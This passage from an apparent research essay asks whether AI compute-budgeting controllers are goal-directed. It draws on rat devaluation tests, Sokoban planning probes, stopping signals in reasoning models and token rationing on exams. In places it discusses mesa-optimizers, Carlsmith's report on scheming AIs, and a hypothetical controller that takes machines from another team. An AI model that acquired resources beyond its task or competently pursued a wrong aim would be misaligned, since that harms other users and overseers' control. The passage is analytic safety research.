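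The threshold rule is such a case. It keeps running the first pass when the price rises to 0.07, so on its own it isn't an agent. But if the designer searches for a threshold again at the new price, any value of 0.30 or more beats the old 0.25, and the new rule answers at once. Together, the rule and its training adapt as the explicit controller does, but later. The delay depends on how often the owner retrains the rule. A company that retrained it every night on the day's bills would have a system that adapted to a new price by the next morning.

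Whether the explicit controller counts as goal-directed also depends on what changes. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change in what the system's actions bring about from a change in what it gets for the result. A new price changes what it gets, and a controller that takes the price as an input will respond immediately. But if somebody replaces the reasoning model with one for which a first pass raises the chance of a correct answer only from 0.70 to 0.71, a controller whose forecasts come from statistics gathered with the old model still expects 0.76. It computes a VOC of +0.04 and runs a pass whose true VOC is −0.01. Until somebody updates those forecasts, the controller adapts to the new model no more than the threshold rule does.

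Kenton and colleagues think that when we test for goal-directed behavior, we should often include the process that created the system, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This seems right for predicting what a company's systems will tend to do over a year of retraining. But it is wrong to include that process when predicting how a deployed rule will respond, before any retraining, to a price or an option that wasn't in its training.

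### The devaluation test

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it remembers that pressing brings food, or because the lever has come to trigger pressing. Vandaele, Pribut and Janak (2017), in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, describe the first as depending on a response-outcome association and the second as depending on a stimulus-response association. As long as the rat is hungry and pressing brings food, both produce the same behavior.

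In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that separated the two. Rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then taught some rats to avoid the earned pellets and others to avoid the free ones, by injecting them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate that kind. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced nothing. The rats that avoided the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

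The experiment is convincing because the lever delivered no food in the last stage. If it had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, they could only combine what they remembered about the lever with their new distaste for the food, which a rat that just responds to the lever cannot do.

Well-practiced rats often fail the test. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that with extended repetition, goal-directed actions can become habits, which the animal performs more automatically and without the goal in memory. In an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Some were then made ill with injections of lithium chloride, and they ate far fewer sugar pellets than rats injected with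 ordinary salt. In the test without food, both groups pressed the correct lever about equally often. When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less.

The two tests correspond to the two verdicts on the threshold rule. When tested without food, the rat has to act on the rule it already has, like a frozen policy, but when food is present it can relearn, and it adapts.

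In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, three groups of rats had earned the same number of rewards in training, but only two groups pressed less after the reward was devalued, so equal success in training didn't mean equal sensitivity to the goal. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats that kept pressing the lever went to the food tray less often. They had learned that the food was bad, but this changed only how often they visited the tray.

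The matching test for compute changes the token price or the value of a correct answer, and checks whether the system's allocation changes without any retraining. To score it, we can adapt the index that *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* uses for rats, which is the difference between presses for the valued and the devalued reward, divided by their sum. With C_low for the computation used at a low price and C_high for the computation used at a high one, it becomes

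(C_low − C_high) / (C_low + C_high).

The explicit controller runs one pass when the penalty per pass is 0.02 and none when it is 0.07, so its index is 1. The threshold rule runs one pass in both cases, so its index is 0. Changing the value of a correct answer also distinguishes them. If that value rises from 1 to 3, the second pass gains 0.03, which exceeds a penalty of 0.02, so the explicit controller runs it, while the threshold rule still stops after one pass.

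The experimenter has to get several details right:

- The change has to be big enough to matter. Raising the price from 0.02 to 0.04 leaves the best number of passes at one, so both controllers would have an index of 0.
- The system has to be told the new price, and it should show in some other way that it has registered it, as the rats did at the food tray. A language model could state the price correctly and still allocate tokens as before.
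- The test must not give the system scores from which it could learn while the test is running.
- The price has to be one that training didn't cover. A rule that stores "skip the pass when the price is above 0.06" would get a perfect index at 0.02 and 0.07 without comparing anything with a gain.

The last condition limits what the test can prove. A system that passes at new prices, in new combinations with new stakes, is probably using something like a represented gain, but each pass excludes only the rules that are too simple to have produced it. Failure is also ambiguous, because an explicit controller whose programmer hard-coded the price as 0.02 will ignore a new price that arrives by another route, even though it compares estimates at every step. The devaluation test measures behavior but is sensitive to mechanism, and it works best alongside inspection of the system's internals. *Goal-Directed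 Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes intervention-based tests, meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one.

### Disputes over both criteria

Shimi's critics have cited the Go program AlphaGo in arguing against him. The full program searches many possible continuations and picks moves that do well in a lot of them. Its value network, which estimates who is winning from a single position, still plays strong Go without any search. It would be hard to tell from watching them play that the two work differently, but knowing that they do helps predict how each will play in positions nobody has tried.

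Shimi granted that examining a system's inner workings may be an efficient way to extrapolate its behavior, but didn't accept that this makes them part of the definition of goal-directedness. The critics answered that, short of a lookup table like Block's, we are so unlikely to meet two generally capable systems with identical behavior and different inner workings that such cases shouldn't shape the concept. The two sides have little left to dispute in practice, since both want to predict untested behavior. If we know that a budgeting rule doesn't include the price of computation, we can predict that it won't adjust when that price changes.

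Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to judging goal-directedness either by behavior or by mechanism. They argue that we can't tell from behavior whether a system has a given goal or a slightly more detailed one, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, a compute-budgeting system that always answers within two passes could be after correct answers, or after correct answers within two passes, and its choices so far fit either goal. Allowing it a third pass would distinguish these two goals, but there would always be another pair that fit its behavior equally well.

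Rajcic and Søgaard also say that behavior-based measures give odd results when nothing the system does matters. In one case, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so moving at random is as good as any strategy. MEG can handle this case if we grant that both moves have the same utility. The model agent then has no reason to prefer either move, so it predicts the mouse's move no better than a coin flip, and the score is zero. They reply that the result depends on how we formalize the case. That is true, especially for their example of two mice that react to each other, where a model with a single decision-maker doesn't fit.

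They argue against the mechanists that different systems can realize the same goal in radically different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance. Xu and Rivera (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They fine-tuned two versions of a language model on mathematics, one with feedback on every token and the other with feedback on a single random token. A classifier could tell the versions apart by their internal activity, and it still could after both the model and the test moved to another set of mathematics problems.

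We can't conclude much about budgeting from either experiment. Xu and Rivera used sparse feedback as a proxy for goal-directedness, so their classifier detects how a model was trained, and a model trained on one random token per text needn't have a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifier had to find a pattern in raw weights that held across hundreds of separately trained networks. Testing whether one particular network weighs the gain from a computation against the penalty for running it is easier, because a researcher can change the penalty and observe what happens inside that network.

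Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits a system. Even if they're right, there are still facts about whether a controller's code compares estimates of value and whether its allocation of compute changes when the penalty for using compute changes. The case for or against explicit controllers can be stated fully in terms of those facts, without the word "goal".

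Another worry is that the mechanism-based criterion requires too neat a separation between a system's goals and the rest of its machinery. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A clean system has a goal that can be identified separately from the machinery that pursues it, such as a world model and a capacity for planning. In a messy system, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, with no clear boundary between goals and skills.

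Carlsmith connects messiness with being "sphex-ish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*, known for repeating a routine when a small disturbance has made it pointless. Such a system appears to pursue a goal, but its heuristics stop serving that goal when conditions change slightly. He thinks of this as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through unfamiliar tasks, but they also rely on gut instinct and rules like "honesty is the best policy". People also seek power, so messiness alone doesn't make a system safe.

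A budgeting system could be messy in this way. Suppose an agent has learned three habits: to ask for more memory when a program crashes, to extend the time limit when a run times out, and to start a second copy of a job when the first is slow. None of these habits refers to a goal of having more computing power, and a search for a clean representation of that goal would find nothing. Together they would still use up a shared cluster if many jobs crashed, timed out or ran slowly at once. They would also be brittle, because the agent would keep extending the time limit even if doing so started to delete the job's results.

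Carlsmith also suggests that explicit reasoning about means and ends is more likely when an agent must adapt to many environments, and local heuristics when it must act quickly in a narrow range of them. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb may beat one who reasons about every trade, but then do badly trading cryptocurrency. Deciding whether to run another pass is a fast, frequent and narrow choice, so an agent is likely to use heuristics for it, even if it plans explicitly about everything else.

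### Goals about computing and goals about the world

A system can be strongly goal-directed about its own computations without having any goal about the world. The explicit controller in the running example optimizes for a high score on one question, minus a penalty for passes. It is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but they are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world, and this controller searches over only two options, running a pass and stopping.

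MEG lets us state the difference precisely because it measures goal-directedness toward outcomes we specify. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on outcomes it can't affect. A controller that can only continue or stop therefore scores zero on the number of machines its company owns, however well it manages its passes. If it can also request machines, the score can rise above zero. This applies to both a retrained heuristic and the explicit controller.

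Another of their results explains why it is hard to tell from behavior whether a system pursues computation for its own sake. If a system's decisions affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, the system looks at least as directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. A budgeting controller affects correctness only through how much computation each question gets, so it will look at least as directed toward giving particular amounts of computation to easy and hard questions as toward getting correct answers.

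Kenton and colleagues have a test for whether a system values an intermediate variable for itself or only for its effect on an outcome. We cut the link between the variable and the outcome, inform the system, and see what it still responds to. Suppose the extra machines in the running example stop improving answers. The explicit controller's forecast for a request drops from 0.95 to 0.76, the request's VOC becomes 0.76 − 0.76 − 0.10 = −0.10, and the controller stops requesting machines. It had requested them only to improve its answers. If another system still requested more machines when they were cheap and fewer when they were expensive, although they did nothing for its answers, that would be evidence that it valued the machines themselves.

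A heuristic trained to request machines at an uncertainty of 0.24 would keep requesting them after the link was cut, but it wouldn't adjust to anything. By this test, it has no goal concerning machines, either as an end or as a means. It would still take them from the other team, for no benefit, until somebody retrained it or removed the option.

Whether the budgeting component is goal-directed also doesn't determine whether the whole system is. A chess program can use an explicit controller to direct its search and have no goals beyond the game. A language-model agent that plans months ahead can use a fixed threshold to decide when to stop thinking, and the threshold doesn't limit the scope of its plans.

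The table applies the criteria to the running example, using a rule that matches the controller at the training price. The MEG scores cover only the first choice.

| Criterion | Explicit controller | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance, at the training price | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues), at the training price | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MEG, with prices of 0.02 and 0.07 equally common | 0.69 | About 0.15 |
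| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes | No; a large trained network might be |
| Agent (Kenton and colleagues), without retraining | Yes for a new price; for a change in what passes achieve, only with updated forecasts | No |
| Agent, with retraining counted as adapting | Yes | Yes |
| Devaluation test at prices of 0.02 and 0.07 | Index 1 | Index 0 |
| Goal about machines, when the menu is only "continue" or "stop" | No | No |

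## What trained systems have been found to track when they budget

Nobody can read a large trained network the way we can read the threshold rule, so researchers look for quantities that the network's internal activity tracks, then change that activity and check whether the network's behavior changes too.

### Pacing in a puzzle game

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a recurrent network for the game, which carries its internal state over from move to move. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before every move, and no built-in planner or budgeting component.

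In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this design by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. It earned 1 point for each of the four boxes it put on a target and 10 for finishing, and lost 0.1 for every move. The network had no way to pause, but it could gain time by walking in a circle without touching a box. The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five moves.

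Walking in a circle gives the network more time to compute but subtracts 0.1 from its score per move. A level solved in 30 moves scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11, while a level that runs to the limit of 120 moves with three boxes in place scores 3 − 12 = −9. The difference is 20, so by this estimate six moves of pacing, which subtract 0.6, are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a solution by more than 3 percentage points. (Training also discounted later rewards, which increases the penalty for delay.) When the researchers ran the network for six extra turns at the start without letting it move, its success rate rose by 4.7%. Pacing on every level would therefore gain little or nothing, and a good budgeting rule would have the network pace only where its plan needs more work.

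The researchers read the plan with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict which way a box will leave each square from the network's internal activity. They scored its predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and penalizes both misses and false alarms. At the start of a cycle, the probe's F1 was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. So the network tends to move in cycles when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during those cycles.

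Those results are correlations, and difficult levels might produce both the poor plans and the pacing. The interventions are stronger evidence. Giving the network six extra turns at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers waited until the network was about to walk in a circle and made it stand still for as many turns as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it had without the intervention for 30 steps or more. Pacing therefore helps the network mostly by giving it time to compute.

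They also retrained the network with the option of standing still, at penalties from 0.05 to 0.1 per turn. The lower the penalty, the more the network stood still instead of walking, which is further evidence that it paces mostly to gain time. But the total time spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed. A controller that weighed gains against the penalty would usually take more time if the penalty were halved, unless the gain fell sharply after the first few turns. The networks also solved different shares of levels, between 60% and 70%, so the comparison isn't a clean test of how they respond to the penalty.

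### A plan without a price

A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. The box-direction probe had an F1 of 86%, and when the researchers edited the network's activity to change the probe's prediction, the next action changed to match in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. A similar probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72%, but editing the activity it relied on changed the action in only 7% of cases. The network's behavior depends much more on the box plan than on what the second probe detected.

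Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found plans in a network of this kind and changed its behavior by intervening on them. They ran these interventions on 200 handcrafted levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard ones. After watching the plans form, Bush and colleagues made the qualitative judgment that the network's method closely resembles a search that works forward and backward at the same time.

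*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) made the mechanism clearer. The network's state consists of 96 grids of numbers, with a value for each square of the board. In 59 of these grids, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will later leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased the information those 59 grids carried over from earlier moves, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 grids lowered the rate by 10.5%, while erasing it from a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger drop wasn't just due to erasing more grids.

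Learned connections extend a path square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it. When two paths for a box conflict, the one with the higher value suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

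So this network compares options, although nobody designed it to. In 2024 the group found no such mechanism and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search among plans. But in 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues called it a mesa-optimizer, the term Hubinger and colleagues use for a trained network that runs its own search. Taufeeque's group analyzed one network in detail and found the same main components in four others.

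The only comparison anyone has found in the network is between routes for boxes, not between computing more and acting now. The values on those routes leave out the penalty of 0.1 per move, which is also the penalty for thinking time. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects box to target first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one.

The 2024 work looked for other quantities that a budgeting component might use. A probe for whether the network was currently in a cycle had an F1 of 31%, not much better than the 13% for always guessing yes. A probe for the score the network expected explained at least 98% of the variance at every layer, but the researchers suspect that the probe was just counting the squares the agent would step on. An expected score isn't a value of computation (VOC) in any case, and they didn't train a probe to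 predict how much another turn would improve the plan.

A rule such as "stay away from the boxes until the plan is complete" would account for all of these results. A system following it would pace when its plan is poor, pace less after extra turns, and take about the same amount of extra time however heavily time is penalized. The rule is similar to the threshold on uncertainty. The network could still contain an estimate of the gain, but the results so far can be explained without one.

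### Learning when to stop a search

The Sokoban network had to learn that walking could gain it time. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) instead gives an agent an explicit option to stop searching. It modifies Thinker, an agent that explores possible future moves in a search tree and uses a neural network to pick which branch to look at next. Thinker always searches for a fixed number of steps before each real move. Wang added an action that ends the search, and trained the network by reinforcement learning on its score minus a small penalty for each search step.

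In each task, the agent chose from nine items with different weights and values to pack a knapsack that held 20 pounds. The best possible packing scored 1. Two other versions of the task added a bonus of 1 or 2 for a perfect packing.

On the plain task, agents trained with a higher penalty for searching searched less, going from 7.9 steps per move at a penalty of 0.0001 to 3.0 at 0.002. They beat the best fixed amount of search at every penalty, scoring 0.933 against 0.900 at the highest. With a bonus of 1 for a perfect packing, agents used about seven steps at every penalty from 0 to 0.004. That may be sensible, because if a perfect packing takes about seven steps to find, a shorter search forfeits the bonus and a longer one adds little.

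The agents also distributed their search differently. On the plain task, one agent didn't search before choosing its first item and searched more as the knapsack filled. With a bonus of 2, another often used the maximum of 20 steps before its first item and fewer later. Wang attributes this to the risk that a bad first choice rules out the bonus. An agent that estimated gains would behave this way, but so would one that had learned a fixed habit of searching hard at the start, and Wang didn't examine the networks to see which it was.

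A separate agent was trained for each search penalty, so these results show that training responds to the penalty, not that a finished agent would respond to a change in it. Training also missed some good rules. With a bonus of 2, the agent trained with no penalty used 19.8 steps per move and scored 2.672, while the agent trained at a penalty of 0.0005 used 9.8 steps and scored 2.789 after penalties. The second agent's rule would score even higher without penalties, so the first agent searched about twice as much for a worse result. At the high penalty of 0.008, with a bonus of 1, the trained agent cut its search to 3.8 steps and scored 1.212, while a fixed nine steps would have scored 1.600.

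### A stopping signal in language models

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by writing an end-of-thinking marker. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, asked whether such models write the marker at the right time. They gave 500 mathematics problems to three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and recorded where the correct answer first appeared. In more than half of the samples, the model kept reasoning after that point. In one example, it reached the answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

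Not all of that extra text was a budgeting mistake. The researchers had the answer key and the model didn't, so given what it knew, a check might have had a positive VOC even when the answer turned out to be correct.

Their main evidence came from a different way of generating text. Ordinary sampling writes one chain, a token at a time. Their search keeps several partial chains and extends each with its most likely next tokens. It then retains the chains with the highest average log-probability,

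Φ = (1/k) · Σ log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

where x is the question, y₁ to y_k are the tokens so far and π is the probability the model gives each token. The search finishes when the end-of-thinking marker appears among the likely next tokens of a chain.

On 100 of the problems, a 7-billion-parameter model using ordinary sampling was correct 84% of the time and used an average of 3,419 tokens. With the search, keeping four chains, it was correct 92% of the time and averaged 2,609 tokens. When the researchers ranked chains by the probability of the newest token alone, accuracy fell to 79%, so the benefit came from scoring the whole chain. As they widened the search using whole-chain scores, the marker ranked first among the candidates whenever it appeared. They concluded that the models implicitly know when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides this ability.

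The experiments support a weaker claim, that the models' probabilities contain information about when to stop that ordinary sampling doesn't use. But Φ measures how predictable the text was to the model. It doesn't include the compute a token uses or a forecast of what more reasoning would achieve. A model that becomes confident and then gives the marker a high probability is following something like the threshold rule. Huang and colleagues changed how they sampled from the models but didn't alter the models' internal activity, so their experiments don't show what inside a model makes the marker likely.

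The shorter chains also did not save computation during the search. With four chains in progress at once, the model generated roughly 8,900 tokens of reasoning per problem to find one chain of about 2,200, whereas ordinary sampling used about 3,100. The saving came from a second step, training models on a mixture of attempts, two of every eight found by a version of the search. On the full set of 500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 91.6% correct with 3,871 tokens to 93.0% with 2,141. The same reinforcement learning without the search reached 92.0% with 3,219 tokens.

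### Rationing a shared budget

A model working on one question can budget fairly well by stopping once it is confident. Confidence isn't enough when several questions share a budget, because each token used on one question is unavailable for the others.

Let question i be worth vᵢ points, let pᵢ(tᵢ) be the chance of answering it correctly after tᵢ tokens, and let B be the total budget. The best plan maximizes

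Σ vᵢ · pᵢ(tᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢ ≤ B.

If each further token on a question helps less than the one before, the limit on total tokens implies a minimum gain per token, λ, as it did for the samples that Damani and colleagues allocated. The model should work on each question until another token would add less than λ, and skip any question on which even the first token would add less. λ is the gain that the token would have added on another question.

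A question often earns no points until the model has solved it, so the relevant measure is points per token for the whole solution. For example, a model might have 3,000 tokens for three questions. The first is worth 2 points and needs 2,000 tokens, the second is worth 10 and needs 1,500, and the third is worth 6 and needs 1,000. A model that skips the first question earns 16 points, while one that takes them in order finishes the first, runs out of tokens during the second, and earns 2.

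In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on exams with 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The researchers gave each model all the questions, their point values and the total budget before it started, and let it work in any order.

The models mostly worked through the exams from top to bottom. The correlation between a question's position and when a model worked on it was 0.68. Later questions got fewer tokens, and the correlation between position and tokens strengthened from −0.17 with five questions to −0.48 with 20. The correlation between points and tokens was 0.00 with five questions and only 0.11 with 20. Harder questions got more tokens, but this correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams got longer, even though good rationing matters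 more when the budget is tight. On the longest exams, the open models did substantial work on only about 8 of the 20 questions.

To judge whether the models had chosen the right questions, the researchers ran each model on each question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens. They ranked the questions by points per token used, counting wrong answers as zero, and compared the questions a model worked on in the exam with the same number of top-ranked ones. On ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the two sets overlapped by 59%, the same as random choice would give. The questions a model worked on overlapped by 76% with the earliest questions in the exam.

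The ranking relies on one attempt per question, so it is a rough guide to what each question needed. Two further comparisons don't depend on the ranking. With 20 questions in one prompt, all seven models scored lower, by 5.0 percentage points on average, than when each question came separately with a twentieth of the budget. Separate prompts also prevent the questions from interfering with each other, which may explain part of the gap. When easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the two DeepSeek-V4 models' scores by 16 to 19 points on average. A model that rationed its budget well would score about the same in either order. The smaller models' scores changed much less.

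Asking the models to plan their allocation had a limited effect. On 20-question exams, the five open models did substantial work on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but they did not focus on the questions worth the most points. The correlation between a question's points and the tokens used on it fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

Some of Fan and colleagues' detailed results suggest a partial exception to their conclusion that the models hardly respond to point values. On exams with the hardest questions first, they changed only the points, not the questions or their order. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation between position and working order was 0.55 when the hard questions were worth most and −0.25 when the easy ones were, so in the second case the model tended to start with the later questions. Three of the other four open models shifted the same way, but less. These models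 seem to use point values to some extent when choosing where to start, though they barely use them when deciding how long to continue.

### Tracking uncertainty or tracking gain

These results could mean that a trained budgeting rule tracks a crude sign of difficulty, such as an unfinished plan or low confidence in the answer. They could also mean that the rule contains a partial estimate of the value of computation (VOC) and uses it badly. Both interpretations predict the same behavior on many problems, because an unsure system usually gains from thinking longer. They predict different behavior on questions the system can't solve however long it thinks, where uncertainty stays high but the gain is almost zero.

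The exams included questions of that kind. In the ten-question exams with random point values, the models had already failed 24% of the questions they worked on when given each one alone with the large budget. These questions took 32% of all the tokens, or about one and a half times as many tokens each as the questions the models could solve. We would expect this if the models keep working while they are unsure. Models that tracked the gain from further work would tend to give up sooner, though they would still need some tokens to find out that a question was hopeless, and a model that failed once might succeed on another attempt.

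The same simple rule explains most of the rationing results. A model that works on each question until it is confident, and then moves on, will follow the printed order, run short of tokens for later questions and ignore the points. A model that estimated gains on the current question without knowing λ could follow much the same order. But points multiply the gain, so a full VOC estimate would make a model work longer on valuable questions, and the models barely did. The evidence on amount of effort therefore favors the simple rule. The Qwen3 model's choice of where to start and the unused information that Huang and colleagues found are better evidence for VOC estimation, but neither requires a forecast of gain, since points and apparent difficulty would be enough to explain the first and confidence would be enough to explain the second.

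The rationing study also didn't include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its prompts gave the total budget but no running count of the tokens used. A model that estimated the gains well could still ration badly if it miscounted the tokens it had left.

An experiment could separate uncertainty from gain. A researcher would interrupt a model partway through its reasoning and make it answer 100 times from that point, to measure its current chance of being correct. The researcher would then let it reason for another 500 tokens in 100 different ways and measure the chance again. The difference is the gain. Among points where the current chance is 0.70, some will have a gain of 0.06 and others none. If the model stops more often where the gain is zero, it is using the gain or something closely related to it. Equal stopping rates would show that it isn't using the gain.

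A researcher could train a probe on the same measurements to look for the gain in the model's activity. Finding it there wouldn't show that the model uses it, as the Sokoban probe for the agent's direction illustrates, so the researcher would also have to raise or lower the represented gain and see whether the model reasons for longer or stops sooner. If the probe predicted the gain well but editing the representation had no effect, the model would contain an estimate that its budgeting doesn't use. If editing did change when the model stopped, its budgeting rule would use the gain, which is one of the two quantities in the VOC comparison. The researcher could then run the devaluation test, which changes the penalty for computation without retraining, to see whether the rule also uses that penalty.

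## Whether heuristics fail more safely in unfamiliar conditions

A learned budgeting rule will eventually encounter questions unlike any in its training, and the k · e bound on its disagreements with an explicit controller is not guaranteed to hold for those questions. Both kinds of controller will make mistakes on them. Which fails more safely depends on how much harm the mistakes do, whether anyone notices them, and whether the system stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

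The first two multiply. If a system fails on a share r of its questions, each failure does harm h, and the system handles n questions before somebody notices and corrects it, the total harm is

r · h · n.

On the scale of the running example, where a correct answer is worth 1, a rule that wastes a pass on 5% of questions loses 0.02 per wasted pass. If the owner spots the extra spending after 10,000 questions, the total loss is 10. A rule that rushes one safety check every 10,000 questions, and so allows damage worth 100, does ten times as much harm over the same period. Because this error doesn't show up as extra spending, it could easily continue for a million questions, by which time the harm would be 10,000.

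Competence affects both h and n. A delivery robot with a broken camera drives into the nearest wall and stays there, but one that can navigate and has the wrong address crosses the city and hands the parcel to a stranger. Anyone who watches the second robot drive will think it is working.

A system that budgets compute can fail by wasting it, by thinking too little, or by competently pursuing a wrong aim. Wasting compute mostly loses money and time, and the waste shows up on the bill. Thinking too little produces wrong answers that look like any other answers. People fear that a controller that acquires machines will competently pursue a wrong aim.

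### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a distinction between direct and amortized optimizers that predicts how the two kinds of controller should behave in new situations. A direct optimizer works out the best response when the situation arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. In symbols, a direct optimizer in situation s picks

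a(s) = argmax over a of U(a, s),

where U is its objective. An amortized optimizer does its optimizing beforehand, by choosing the adjustable numbers φ of a network f:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of L(a*, f_φ(s)).

The average is over recorded situations s and good responses a*, and L penalizes the network for departing from those responses. In a new situation, the system outputs f_φ*(s). An explicit controller is a direct optimizer with a short list of options, and a budgeting heuristic is an amortized optimizer.

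Direct and amortized optimization can use the same objective. Suppose a designer has a program that scores answers. The designer can optimize directly by sampling 100 answers from a model and delivering the one with the highest score, or amortize the optimization by training the model until its first answer tends to score well.

Millidge expected direct optimizers and amortized systems to differ in safety. With more compute, a direct optimizer searches further and may arrive at behavior completely unlike its past behavior. An amortized system extends patterns from its training data, so it is likely to stay near its past behavior, and designers can shape it through the data as well as the reward. More compute makes it model the data more closely, which improves safety if the data contain little dangerous behavior. The main remaining risk is misgeneralization, in which the network extends a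 pattern wrongly. Millidge thought future systems would probably mix the two methods, and that mainly amortized ones were likely to be much safer.

Commenters on the argument raised objections that also apply to budgeting. One was that imitating data doesn't make a system harmless, because a network could learn nearly any pattern of behavior, including skilled planning. Another was that the known trends Millidge hopes to use to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs describe how errors shrink on inputs like the training data. Nobody can list all the unfamiliar inputs to check whether errors shrink on them too.

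A third objection applies to reinforcement learning, where the system gathers its own data by trying options. If it tries a harmful option and earns a reward, the amortized rule will repeat it, just as a retrained threshold rule requests machines once the menu includes them. It may be as hard to keep such options out of the data as to stop a search from finding them.

An amortized network might also run a search internally. Millidge thought this would be difficult for a network that makes one pass through a fixed number of layers, but easier for one that reads its own earlier output. The Sokoban network, which carries its state from move to move, did learn to compare routes. Reasoning models read everything they write, so the prediction that amortized systems won't search is weakest for them, and they are the systems that most need to budget compute.

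### What a heuristic cannot do

A rule that can only output "continue" or "stop" cannot produce a new kind of action, even in an unfamiliar situation. A language model that can run commands lacks this protection because it can write any command.

A heuristic also doesn't maximize a score while it runs, so it doesn't select computations because an error made their scores too high. Suppose an explicit controller reads the price of a pass from a billing service, and a bug turns 0.02 into −0.02. A pass that improves nothing now has a VOC of 0 − (−0.02) = +0.02, so the controller never stops. The threshold rule doesn't read the price, so it runs one pass and answers as usual.

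Ignoring information helps less when the information is correct. Suppose a question lacks a number that the answer depends on, so the system's uncertainty stays at 0.90 however long it works. Under the rule "continue while uncertainty exceeds 0.25", the system will run passes until something else stops it. An explicit controller that predicts a gain of 0.06 from the first pass will also start work, but it can compare the result with its forecast. If it halves the forecast after each pass that achieves nothing, its next estimates are 0.03 and 0.015. The VOC falls from +0.04 to +0.01 and then to −0.005, so the controller stops after two passes.

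The heuristic makes no forecasts, so it can't detect a forecast error. A designer could add a different warning sign, such as "stop if two passes in a row leave uncertainty unchanged". That rule would work equally well here without any VOC comparison, but the designer has to think of it first. An explicit controller that never revises its forecasts would keep computing for as long as the original heuristic.

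A heuristic that does no search at run time is still the product of a search during training. If the training score has a flaw, the heuristic may exploit it on every question.

### Questions with a missing premise

The question "What is the value of a?" has no answer unless a is defined. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, wrote thousands of tokens about it over several minutes and then answered 2. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) report this example in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They also removed one necessary number from each of 582 grade-school mathematics problems and checked by hand that the problems had become unsolvable.

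On problems with a missing number, R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 on the intact versions. OpenAI's o1 went from 348 to 838. GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, wrote about 200 in both cases. R1 pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the number, only 16.5% of the time. GPT-4o did so 46.9% of the time and o1 55.7%, so some reasoning models thought longer and still judged well when to decline.

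In 95.5% of its responses, R1 wrote that the problem might not be solvable, on average at about the second step. It then used the extra tokens to reread the question, suggest what the user might have meant and propose assumptions. Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers without limiting length enough. They also found that the behavior transfers easily to other models. After they trained a smaller model on just 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote more on every kind of problem and declined to answer less often.

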